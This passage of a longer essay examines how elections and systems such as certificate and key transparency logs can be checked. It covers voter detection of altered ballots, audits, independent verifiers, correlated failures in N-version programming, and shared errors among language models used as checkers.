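Corrupt software in a voting machine can select which ballots to alter based on which contests a voter skips, how long the voter spends on the review screen and whether the voter uses large text or an audio ballot. A voter with impaired vision may find it especially hard to check the printout.

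Bernhard and colleagues found several patterns that a cheat might use. Of the people who noticed the error, 74% had voted in every contest, compared with 63% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some people who had voted for only one party caught the error because a candidate from another party stood out, so a cheat might prefer voters who split their votes. The choice of contest could matter too. Among people who had no prompt, 5 of 37 caught a change in one of the five most prominent contests, such as the race for governor, compared with 2 of 54 for a change further down the ballot.

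Checks that use cryptography can have the same weakness. On Helios, the voter's computer encrypts the vote, and the voter can challenge the encryption as many times as they like before casting a ballot. Corrupt software on the computer can count the challenges. If most people make none, it can alter the vote the first time it encrypts one. If most people make exactly one challenge and then vote, it can encrypt the vote correctly the first time and alter it the second, and only the few people who challenge twice will detect the change.

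Kiayias and colleagues prove that a large fraud can escape detection if too many voters make the same number of challenges, or if the number of challenges predicts who won't look up their vote afterwards. An earlier proof that Helios was verifiable avoided the problem by assuming that voters toss a coin each time to decide whether to make another challenge, which would make their behaviour unpredictable. Kiayias and colleagues do not expect any real voter to do this.

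### How many complaints raise an alarm

When voters complain that a ballot-marking device printed the wrong name, officials have to decide whether the number of complaints is unusual. Bernhard and colleagues calculate how many complaints a successful fraud would cause.

Suppose that n people vote and the winner's margin is m, as a share of all votes. To change the winner, a cheat needs at least n × m/2 wrong ballots to reach the ballot box. If voters catch and correct a share d of the misprints, the cheat has to misprint more ballots to make up for it, or n × m ÷ (2(1 − d)) in total. A share d of these lead to complaints. The share of all voters who complain will therefore be more than

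m × d ÷ (2(1 − d))

Suppose a cheat misprints just enough ballots to reverse a margin of 0.5%, which triggers an automatic recount in many states. At the 6.6% detection rate from Ann Arbor, 0.018% of voters would complain. In a state with a million voters, the cheat would misprint almost 2,700 ballots and about 177 people would complain. If each polling place served 1,000 voters, only about one in six polling places would receive a complaint.

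As voters detect a larger share of misprinted ballots, complaints rise slowly at first and then much faster. Each correction adds a complaint and also forces the cheater to misprint another ballot, which someone else may notice. At a detection rate of 86%, the highest in Ann Arbor, at least 1.5% of voters would complain.

Some complaints will come from voters' own mistakes, so officials might investigate only if 0.1% of voters complained, and consider a step as drastic as a new election only if 1% did. At a 0.5% margin, voters would have to catch about 29% of misprints to reach the lower threshold and 80% to reach the higher one. In Ann Arbor, only people with a list of candidates did that well. The detection rate needed may be even higher, because the formula assumes that the cheat picks voters at random.

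Voters would need to catch a much smaller share of misprints if few people used the machines. In Maryland most voters mark their ballots by hand, and only 1.8% use a ballot-marking device. To change a result with a 0.5% margin, a cheat would have to alter a large share of those device users' ballots. Complaints would reach 1% of the group even if voters caught only 6.7% of the misprints. If 5% of the state's voters used the machines, they would have to catch 17% of the misprints to reach the same level of complaints.

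### Why a complaint may prove nothing

Even a large number of complaints may not settle whether a machine cheated. Appel and colleagues point out that nobody else sees, or should see, what a voter enters on the touchscreen. A typical machine no longer displays the choices by the time the printout comes out. Even if it did, corrupt software could change the screen to match a false printout. Voters could film themselves, but that would undermine the secret ballot and is illegal in most places.

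In one example, a machine switches 5% of the votes. One voter in ten checks carefully, and half of the careful checkers whose votes were switched notice the error, so one in 400 of all voters asks for a new ballot. The switched votes that go uncorrected still shift the margin by more than 9 percentage points.

It is hard to say what officials should do about that one voter in 400. Cancelling the election would invite false allegations, as it would with internet voting. Examining the machines might turn up proof of tampering, but a clean result would not prove that they had worked properly. Even if officials did find tampering, they could not work out how people had meant to vote.

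Appel and colleagues therefore propose two requirements. A voting system is *contestable* if a software fault that changes the outcome can always produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is *defensible* if officials can always produce convincing public evidence for a correct outcome, even if something went wrong, which protects an honest election from false complaints. Hand-marked paper ballots meet both requirements if officials store them securely and audit them well. Ballot-marking devices meet neither, so Appel and colleagues want everyone who can mark a ballot with a pen to do so.

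Wallach replies that marking ballots by hand has problems too. Some people cannot see or mark a paper ballot without help, and others leave ambiguous marks or miss a contest because of a bad layout. A machine can offer audio and several languages, and can warn voters about contests they have skipped. Maryland's arrangement keeps these benefits for the people who need them most and makes large-scale fraud on the machines much harder to hide.

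### Receipts that can prove a fault

A verifiable voting system can give voters better evidence than their word. In Scantegrity II, which Takoma Park used, voters fill in an oval on a paper ballot with a special pen, and a short code appears. They can write down the code and look it up online after the election. Voters see only the codes for the ovals they mark, so a voter who reports a code that officials had assigned to another candidate on the same ballot is unlikely to have guessed it. Such a complaint is strong evidence that someone changed the record.

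With this kind of proof, officials in the million-voter example would not have to decide whether 177 complaints were more than usual, because any one complaint could show that the system had failed. The low reporting rate in the charity vote would still be a problem in a very close race, but a much smaller one in a race where a cheater had to alter thousands of votes.

Finding a fault does not restore the correct result. Appel and colleagues say Scantegrity can recover from fraud because officials can audit and recount its hand-marked paper ballots, not because of its codes.

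Receipts can't settle every dispute. STAR-Vote is a design for a voting machine that prints a paper ballot and encrypts the same choices. If a voter challenges the encryption, anyone can compare its contents with the paper, and a mismatch is public proof of a fault. But if the machine prints and encrypts the same wrong name, the two match, and the voter can't prove they chose someone else.

People may also check more often when a result looks wrong. Moher and colleagues tested this in an earlier charity vote with 841 participants. Half of the people who opened the results page saw the real winner, a food bank charity, and the other half saw the Church of Scientology named as the winner. In the first group, 22 of 42 people then checked their votes, compared with 32 of 42 in the second. Roughly 26 people in the whole experiment saw a wrong code, but only one reported it.

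If voters can look up their receipts after the count, a shocking result might prompt more of them to check just when extra checks are needed. That doesn't help with printed ballots, which voters have to check before casting them, or with Estonia's app, which stops working long before anyone knows the result. Cheating in a close race may not cause much surprise anyway, because either candidate could plausibly have won.

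### Testing machines during the vote

Wallach would rely less on voters and have auditors test ballot-marking devices during voting. An auditor enters choices from a script on a machine, compares them with the printout, and keeps the test ballot out of the ballot box. Observers can watch the whole test because it reveals nobody's vote. A wrong name on the printout is public evidence that the machine is faulty.

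Officials usually test machines before an election, but corrupt software can behave properly until election day. A test that looks like an ordinary voter is much harder for the software to detect. If the machines alter 1% of ballots at random, 500 such tests have a 99.3% chance of catching at least one error. In Harris County, Texas, where about 1.2 million people voted in 2018, Wallach estimates that two trained auditors at each of 52 early voting sites could complete the 500 tests by running less than one per site per day.

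Philip Stark, one of Wallach's critics, objects that the software could target voters whom auditors are unlikely to imitate, such as those who are very slow or use large text. Wallach would base the test scripts on past ballots and machine records to match real voters' choices and habits, and would use dice to make the tests unpredictable. He considers this a manageable engineering problem, but his paper does not include a working version.

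Small contests are harder to protect. The city of Baytown had about 9,000 voters on its local questions in the same Harris County election. If a cheat altered 2,000 of their ballots, 300 tests spread across the county would have about a 40% chance of catching one. With 400 altered ballots, the chance would be about 10%. Wallach concedes that officials would need other methods, such as extra tests wherever they suspect trouble.

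He also suggests counting how many voters ask for a new ballot. If 1% normally do, a county with 200,000 voters should expect about 2,000 requests, and 74 more than that would be statistically unusual. This test is far more sensitive than a threshold of 0.1% of voters, but it could still miss a fraud. At a 0.5% margin and a 6.6% detection rate, the formula from Bernhard and colleagues gives only about 35 complaints in that county, fewer than the 74 needed. With 1.2 million voters, it gives about 212 complaints, which is more than the roughly 180 extra requests that would be unusual in a county that large.

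The alarm also requires officials to know the normal rate very precisely. If a confusing ballot raised the rate from 1% to 1.1%, a county with 200,000 voters would have 200 extra requests without any fraud. Wallach acknowledges that nobody will know the normal rate until ballot-marking devices are in wide use.

If a test catches a machine altering votes, officials still cannot recover the original votes. Wallach would treat the attack like a hurricane on election day, so a governor could declare an emergency and hold the election again, perhaps with different equipment. Appel and colleagues consider having to vote again a reason not to use the machines for most voters.

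## The case that a few specialists can check for everyone

Few voters check their own votes, but a universal check needs only one competent party with the published data. If that party finds that a proof fails, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm it, so the party's reputation doesn't matter, and neither does the number of other verifiers that approved the record. False alarms do little harm, since others can see that the proof holds.

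A few verifiers can therefore give strong protection. If each of five organisations has a 70% chance of running the check properly and reporting what it finds, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Any fault they share would raise that chance.

The argument assumes that the data are public, that someone runs the check and is free to speak, and that others can repeat it. Several systems in daily use depend on these assumptions, which don't always hold.

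### Public logs of website certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it must check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a signed statement from a company called a certificate authority that links the web address to an encryption key. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted authorities, and any authority on the list can sign a certificate for almost any address. One careless authority therefore puts everyone at risk. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates.

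Certificate Transparency was a response to that attack. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, although the logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate.

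Each log is a transparency log, built so that anyone can detect later changes. The operator calculates a hash of every entry, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until a single hash, the root, is left. Changing any entry would change the root. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries, the operator needs only about 30 hashes. A similarly short proof shows that a new version of the log contains everything in the old one. Apple uses a public log of this kind for the software on its AI servers.

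### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an American internet company, runs a service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up websites' numerical addresses for millions of devices. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. All twelve were in the public logs, but the first public report appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued.

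Few organisations were better placed to notice than Cloudflare, which operates certificate logs and sells a service that warns customers about suspicious certificates. But its alert system didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. The company also hadn't switched on alerts for all its own domains, because poor filtering produced more alerts than staff could handle.

Cloudflare also misjudged warnings that two people sent through its official channel for security problems on 2 and 3 September. It began to investigate only after a message on a public mailing list later on 3 September. The response was quick after that. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, began blocking the certificates about ten hours later, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

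Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, and Fina said it had issued them for internal tests. Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not trust Fina by default. Still, Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". Most programs that use a service like 1.1.1.1 don't require certificates to be logged, so an authority that wanted to hide these could have kept them out of the logs.

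The case both supports and weakens the argument for specialists. Outsiders caught an error that the victim had missed, and they could prove it to everyone because the certificates were public. But the certificates had been public for a year and a half before anyone caught the error. Nor could everyone complete the check, because only Cloudflare knew for certain that it had not ordered the certificates. Outsiders had good reason to be suspicious because the certificates named a fictional company, "TEST D.D.", and mostly unregistered websites, which are clues a careful forger would not leave.

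### Checking the logs themselves

A website owner who searches the logs has to trust that the operators published what they promised to. A dishonest operator could sign a timestamp for a false certificate and never add it to the log. *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022) surveys ways to catch this. Each browser could ask the log for proof, but Google's *Opt-in SCT Auditing* points out that this would tell the log's operator which sites people visit.

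Google therefore has its browser, Chrome, report a small random sample. This began with users who had opted in to extra security features, and as of 2021 Google planned to extend it, in a more private form, to everyone who had not turned off the browser's basic protections (DeBlasio, *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, 2021). For users who opted in, Chrome uploads the certificate, its timestamps and the site's name from a small share of connections, according to a member of Chrome's team in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (2023).

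Sampling protects the public from mass surveillance much better than it protects a chosen victim. The formula for voters' receipts also applies here. Suppose Chrome reports one connection in 10,000. If an attacker uses a hidden certificate in 30,000 connections, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will be in the sample, but if the attacker uses it only ten times, against a single journalist, the chance is 0.1%.

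A dishonest operator could also create a split view by showing the victim a version of the log with the false entry and everyone else a clean version. Each version looks sound on its own, so someone has to compare them. Outside parties called witnesses do this by signing the log's current root only if it is consistent with every version they signed before. According to transparency.dev, a site for developers of such logs, one witness is enough to prove that an operator has only added entries, but detecting split views takes a set of witnesses.

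Requiring more signatures makes it harder for an operator to show users conflicting versions, but it also makes the system easier to halt. If there are n witnesses and users require q signatures, an operator with two conflicting versions needs q signatures on each. At least 2q − n witnesses then have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness can be enough. If users require all five, every witness has to be dishonest, but one broken computer can halt the system.

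Some witnesses are still run as a favour to other developers, including several run by IPng Networks, a Swiss network operator, according to its *Certificate Transparency*. Google has test witnesses, and transparency.dev reports that it is still preparing one for full use. Google also does much of the checking of certificate logs. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy says that Google tests new logs at random before the browser accepts them, including whether they look the same to every observer.

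### Key logs in messaging apps

WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the recipient can read them, but a sender's phone gets the recipient's encryption key from the company's server. If an attacker replaces that key with their own, the sender will unknowingly encrypt messages that the attacker can read. Each company now records its users' keys in a transparency log.

Cloudflare has audited WhatsApp's log since September 2024. Meunier and Galicer describe its two jobs in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. Each time WhatsApp publishes a new version of the log, Cloudflare signs and dates its root and makes sure there is only one version with that number. It then runs a slower check that WhatsApp made only permitted changes since the last version. Cloudflare sees hashes, not names or phone numbers. The proofs are public, so anyone can download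 them and repeat the work.

In practice, the work is too demanding for most people, and even Cloudflare has had trouble. WhatsApp is supposed to publish a new version every 30 seconds. In *Auditing Key Transparency*, Galicer, Meunier and Lewi describe an incident in which publication stalled and the backlog made the proofs six times larger, which was more than Cloudflare had planned for. Cloudflare stopped signing until engineers fixed the problem. The speakers, two from Cloudflare and one from WhatsApp, blame the shortage of auditors on the cost of such a large system, a lack of expertise and the variety of competing designs.

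Better cryptography could reduce the work of checking. Hafezi, Shirzad and colleagues (2026) write in *Aegon* that no existing system lets ordinary users' devices audit a log for billions of people while publishing updates quickly. Their design does both for a log with about 4 billion entries, using proofs that are smaller than 30 kilobytes and take less than 65 milliseconds to check. At the same scale, proofs from WhatsApp's published software would be roughly two gigabytes each, about 80,000 times larger. If messaging companies adopted such a design, every user's phone could audit the log.

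Signal introduced its log in August 2026 with three auditors: Cloudflare, Signal itself and the American security firm Trail of Bits (2026). The app accepts a version of the log only if all three have endorsed its history within the last seven days. One honest auditor can therefore stop a split view by refusing to sign, although a malicious server could maintain one for up to a week before the app warned anyone. The seven-day window gives auditors time to recover from technical trouble. Trail of Bits is unpaid and wrote its auditing program from the specification instead of copying Signal's.

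The auditors can't tell whether the key recorded for a person is that person's. A false key would look to them like any other update, as Yen (2026) explains in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*. Signal's app therefore regularly looks up its own user's entry and compares it with the keys on the phone. Previously, two people had to compare a long number in person or through another channel, and The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit* says almost nobody did.

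Automatic checks largely solve the problem of people who never check. Elections can't fully copy this, because a phone can check against its own stored keys, but a voting machine's only evidence of what the voter wanted is what the voter enters. People also still have to react to warnings. If Signal's app finds an unexpected key, it displays a message that automatic verification is "currently unavailable for your device". Trail of Bits notes that the feature can also be unavailable for harmless reasons, so someone under attack could easily mistake the message for a technical fault.

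### One verifier in two elections

MITRE is the only organisation known to have run a verifier in College Park. It had also written one for an ElectionGuard pilot in Preston, Idaho, in November 2022, and used it to confirm the tally. According to ElectionGuard, 40% of voters there chose to use the system. The official hand count gave a separate check of the result.

MITRE was also part of the project. Microsoft (2023) lists it among the partners in its pilots, and Center for Civic Design's *Introducing ElectionGuard in College Park* (2024) places it in the technology development team, with the companies that built the software and the scanners. MITRE was "independent" only in the sense that it wrote its own program. This is less of a weakness than for a financial auditor, because anyone who distrusts MITRE can run the verifier or write another. But a sceptic in College Park could not have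 looked up the name of an outsider who had checked the count.

The number of parties known to do each job is small even where the potential number is unlimited.

| Job | Who could do it | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Find false certificates in public logs | Anyone, though only the site's owner can be sure | Site owners and monitoring services |
| Check certificates from Chrome users' connections against the logs | Whoever receives the browser's reports | Google |
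| Audit WhatsApp's key log | Anyone with enough computing power | Cloudflare |
| Audit Signal's key log | The auditors that Signal's app recognises | Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits |
| Verify the count in Preston and College Park | Anyone with suitable software | MITRE |

Anyone can run most of these checks, so Cloudflare or MITRE would risk being exposed later if it approved a false record. That risk is smaller if everyone assumes that someone else is checking.

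### Why checking may stop

A system that works well gives people less reason to check it. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) call this the verifier's dilemma in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer*. They studied cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, in which computers called miners competed to add the next block of transactions to a shared record. Miners were supposed to check each other's blocks first. When a check took significant effort, a miner who skipped it got a head start on the next block, so a rational miner had reason to accept unchecked work. In July 2015, some Bitcoin miners skipped the check and built on an invalid block, which temporarily split the network.

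A simple model shows the problem. Suppose a check costs c, exposing a fraud is worth R to the verifier, and a share f of records are fraudulent. Checking pays only if

f × R > c

If a check costs $1,000 and exposing a fraud earns $50,000, checking pays only when more than one record in 50 is fraudulent. Below that rate, verifiers stop checking, cheats notice, and fraud becomes attractive again. In equilibrium, the fraud rate equals the cost of a check divided by the reward for exposing a fraud, here 2%, and verifiers check just often enough that cheats break even on average.

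In this model, harsher penalties for cheats let verifiers check less often and still deter them, so the fraud rate returns to 2%. Lowering it requires making checks easier or more rewarding. Adding verifiers may not help, since each can leave the work to the others.

The model fits some specialists poorly. Trail of Bits earns nothing from its audit of Signal whether or not it finds fraud, and says it does the work to benefit users. Security firms may also gain customers from being known as auditors. Cloudflare's failure to monitor its own certificates fits the model better. Its staff received a large number of alerts, almost all about legitimate certificates, and the company decided they weren't worth the attention.

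One remedy is to pay verifiers. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) suggests rewards for those who find errors and penalties for those who raise false alarms. But if errors are rare, the reward for finding one has to be very large. If one record in 10,000 is fraudulent and a check costs $1,000, the reward has to exceed $10 million for checking to be profitable. An organiser could instead pay for every check, but then a lazy verifier could collect the fee and approve every record without checking it.

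Planted errors can fix both problems. The organiser secretly puts an error into, say, one record in 20 and pays a little over $20,000 to a verifier who finds it. The average payment is then slightly more than the $1,000 it costs to check a record, and verifiers can earn it only by doing the checks. Planted errors also expose lazy verifiers, because one that skips half its checks has about a one in 1,000 chance of finding all of ten planted errors. An election office could hardly plant errors in an official count without causing alarm, but it could send verifiers practice records, some of them faulty, as long as the verifiers could not tell them from real ones.

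The remaining remedy is to require someone to check. Signal builds this requirement into its software, where automatic verification stops working if an auditor fails to sign for a week. A government can also write the requirement into law or a contract. Either ensures that someone signs a report, but not that they looked carefully.

### Observers who may only watch

In Estonia, fewer than one in ten online voters check their votes, so the rest of the evidence has to come from people who can examine the system and the count. The law provides for auditors but gives outside specialists few powers.

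In 2024 a vice-president of Estonia's parliament asked the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), the election-monitoring arm of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to review the country's internet voting rules. ODIHR's *Opinion on the Regulation of Internet Voting* (2025) finds that observers may carry out only "visual observation". They can watch officials set up the encryption keys and count the votes, but Estonia's Supreme Court has ruled that they have no right to run verification checks themselves. Observers can learn very little about whether a computer counts encrypted votes correctly by watching it.

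Observers also have little power to act on what they learn. They can complain if officials violate their right to observe, but not about the election in general. The court has told them that they can ask officials for explanations, publish reports, alert the public and write to parliament. But they can't run the check, and even with proof of an error they couldn't use their role as observers to force a ruling on it. ODIHR concludes that these judgments in effect prevent meaningful observation of internet voting, even if they interpret the current law reasonably.

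The State Electoral Office, which runs internet voting, commissions the audits. It may hire private companies, such as Cybernetica for software and KPMG for audits, according to ODIHR. Officials generally don't publish these contracts because of rules on privacy, security and trade secrets, so the public can't easily see what the auditors had to examine.

A committee of the Estonian Academy of Sciences assessed 30 threats to the system, but published only six and gave the full list to the authorities. According to ODIHR's summary of the committee's analysis, nobody can audit certain technical stages because of how the system works and its dependence on other companies. Even where an audit is possible, the guidelines may leave critical steps unchecked, so much depends on the diligence and ability of individual auditors.

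ODIHR recommends that the law specify who may run universal checks and assign the official controls to independent bodies. It also recommends considering whether to let observers run checks, and wants parliament to consider allowing complaints in the public interest, with suitable deadlines. At present a person whose own rights are at stake has three days to file a complaint with the National Electoral Committee. That may be enough for someone turned away from a polling place, but a specialist would have to obtain the data, run a check, rule out a fault in the verifier and write up the evidence in the same time.

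These changes would bring Estonia much closer to the conditions the one-honest-checker argument needs. Ordinary voters would not have to do anything, and a few universities or political parties could do the checking. Whoever received the data would need to be able to share proof of an error, because otherwise the public would have only one expert's word against another's.

### How much verifiability is enough

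In *Recommendations to OSCE/ODIHR (on How to Give Better Recommendations for Internet Voting)*, Willemson (2026) argues that ODIHR has made election officials' job harder by never saying what would satisfy it. Willemson has a stake in this because he works at Cybernetica, which supplies Estonia's voting software. He reviews ODIHR's five reports on Estonian parliamentary elections from 2007 to 2023, which contain 41 recommendations on internet voting. The reports call for end-to-end verifiability but do not define it precisely or specify what level is sufficient.

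End-to-end verifiability is hard to define. Willemson quotes a definition from the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. Under this definition, a system is in essence end-to-end verifiable if, given stated assumptions about whom to trust, there is only a negligible chance that officials accept a result that doesn't match the votes. Almost any system qualifies if one assumes enough trust. It is more useful to ask which assumptions a system needs and whether they are reasonable, but ODIHR gives no method for answering those questions.

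Willemson uses an attack from the 2023 report as an example. A voter runs a tampered voting program, which sends the correct vote and then crashes. When the voter restarts it and votes again, the program sends a different vote, which replaces the first. It then gives the voter's phone the details of the first vote, so the checking app shows the right choice. The app is designed not to reveal whether it is showing the latest vote, because someone who had forced a voter to vote a certain way could otherwise use it to find out whether the voter had later changed the vote. Willemson wants ODIHR to say which of the two dangers it would rather accept.

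He also argues that a large attack of this kind would not stay hidden, because the chance that nobody reports a crash shrinks quickly as more people run the tampered program. That may be too optimistic. If people reported crashes as rarely as voters reported the error in Moher and colleagues' charity vote, an attacker could change hundreds of votes before even one report was nearly certain. A crash is also poor evidence of fraud, since programs that haven't been tampered with crash too. Willemson acknowledges that it is unclear how many reports should be enough to reject a result. Specialists who check the count could not detect the changed votes, because those votes would look valid to them.

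His complaint about missing criteria is stronger. Recommendations that officials can't fulfil stay on the record, and he says conservative media in Estonia treat them as evidence that internet voting is insecure. One example is the advice to proactively address "all concerns" of people who distrust the results, which he considers impossible because critics keep inventing new ones. ODIHR repeated that advice in its 2025 opinion, which came after the reports he reviewed. There, ODIHR explains the parts of end-to-end verifiability more clearly, but it leaves parliament to define the legal requirements and still doesn't say how much verifiability is enough.

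The two sides also differ over when officials should annul a result. ODIHR wants clear and objective criteria in the law. Willemson replies that a state may want to keep some discretion because lawmakers can't foresee every situation, though he accepts that a strict mathematical definition of verifiability would need fixed criteria. A law that required annulment after any failed check would have voided the College Park election just because two programs calculated a hash differently. But full discretion would let officials ignore a valid proof of fraud. A law could instead require them to publish every failed check, let outsiders repeat it and give a reasoned decision by a fixed date.

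## What makes checkers independent of one another

If each of five checkers misses 30% of frauds, the chance that all five miss the same fraud is roughly 0.2%, but only if the checkers are independent. Checkers are independent if they fail for different reasons, so that learning that one missed a fraud doesn't change the odds that the others missed it too. Five separate organisations may be far from independent if they run the same faulty program, depend on the same client for their income or answer to the same court.

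### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five checkers still misses 30% of frauds, but a fifth of those misses come from one cause that affects all five at once.

1. The shared cause makes everyone miss 0.2 × 30% = 6% of all frauds.
2. Each checker's other misses amount to 24% of all frauds. They fall within the 94% that the shared cause doesn't affect, so the miss rate there is 24 ÷ 94, or about 25.5%.
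3. These other misses are unrelated, so all five checkers miss the same fraud with probability 0.255⁵, or about 0.11%.
4. The total is 6% + 94% × 0.11%, or about 6.1%.

This is 25 times the figure for independent checkers, and adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps.

| Number of checkers | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
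| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 6.0% |

The last column never falls below 6%, no matter how many checkers there are, so a thousand checkers who share this cause do worse than three who are fully independent.

Adding a sixth checker of the same kind would lower the chance that all of them miss a fraud only from 6.1% to 6.0%. A sixth checker unaffected by the shared cause of error would lower it to 1.8%, or to 3.7% if that checker missed 60% of frauds. Once a few good checkers are in place, adding a mediocre one who doesn't share their cause of error can therefore reduce the risk more than adding another expert who does.

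An organiser could estimate the shared part by sending all five checkers the same 100 planted errors. If the checkers were independent, probably none would get past all five. With the shared cause, about six errors would. But the test covers only the kinds of error the organiser thought to plant.

### What checkers can share

Checkers can have at least six things in common that make them fail together.

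| What they share | How it can make them all fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A paymaster | Each loses income by reporting a problem | Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat paid the auditors who measured their pollution |
| An appointer | Whoever appoints them can avoid strict checkers or narrow their task | Estonia's State Electoral Office commissions audits of the internet voting it runs |
| Software and hardware | One bug gives them all the same wrong answer | MITRE wrote its verifier from a specification it had published with the ElectionGuard partners |
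| Information | They all examine the same false or incomplete record | Signal's auditors can't tell whether a key belongs to the person it is listed under |
| A legal system | One court order or secrecy law can silence them all | Signal's three auditors are all American |
| A professional circle | They learned the same assumptions or fear the same colleagues | Designers of verifiable voting systems usually assumed that voters would do their part |

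Who pays and appoints the checkers matters most when only a few approved people have access, because nobody else can repeat the check and contradict them. Shared software and assumptions are dangerous even when anyone can repeat the check, because everyone who relies on the same faulty software or assumptions will make the same error.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program. In N-version programming, N teams work from one specification, and a computer runs all N programs on the same input and takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a version of this for its wing slats and flaps. Two programs ran side by side, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much.

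Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the task with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of an older program that had been through several million tests.

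Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Having programmers at different universities didn't prevent shared failures. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from the University of California, Irvine, failed all of those tests too. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed any of the same tests.

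About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one programmer tested only for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson don't think the specification caused any of the shared faults. They suggest, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

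The result is less discouraging for verifiers than for aircraft, because an aircraft may need the right answer immediately, while verifiers only need to show that something is wrong. One program that disagrees is enough to start an investigation. No test made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, so anyone comparing all 27 would have noticed every failure. With only two or three programs, a shared mistake could easily have gone unnoticed. Even so, a second program can help, as when MITRE's verifier exposed the mismatched hash in College Park.

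Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original conclusions are fairly modest. The experiment used short programs and only one task, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson reject the assumption that versions fail independently, but they don't reject N-version programming itself, and they suggest that using more versions might make up for the shared failures.

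Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish whether programs fail independently if the programs hardly ever fail. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs. If they are independent, they will fail together once in 10 billion runs, and testers would need about 30 billion runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen once. Election verifiers are similarly hard to test, because known frauds are too rare to show how often all the verifiers would miss one. People therefore have to judge independence mostly by what the verifiers share.

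### AI models as extra checkers

Cost used to limit N-version programming mostly to safety-critical systems. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program. Models could also serve as cheap extra checkers, for instance by reading audit records or looking for flaws in a proof. But an extra model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the others.

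Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71, on which every model had answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This happened 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard, compared with 13% by chance, and 60% of the time on the smaller one, compared with 33% by chance.

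Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Using the best model from each of several companies may therefore provide much less independence than it appears to.

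Shared mistakes also distort how models grade one another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others' answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. As a result, it overestimated the accuracy of models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

In another part of the study, 20 simulated firms each chose a model at random to rank the same job applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. The firms may have been right to agree on some of these applicants, who were a poor fit for the job, but adding more firms helped the group far less than it would have if the rankings had been independent.

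None of these tasks involved detecting fraud, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. A more recent test on legal questions found greater overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

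That last figure is useful only if people can recognise a right answer when they see it. In a legal quiz, nothing distinguishes one correct model from 14 that are wrong, but in an election record, others can confirm a failed proof once one model has found it. AI checkers should therefore be most useful for errors that are hard to find but easy to confirm, and people shouldn't dismiss a reported error because most models missed it.

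Some of the measured overlap may also come from flawed questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and examined the 160 that every model got wrong. All 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. The paper attributes this agreement to flaws in the test.

### Who pays the auditor

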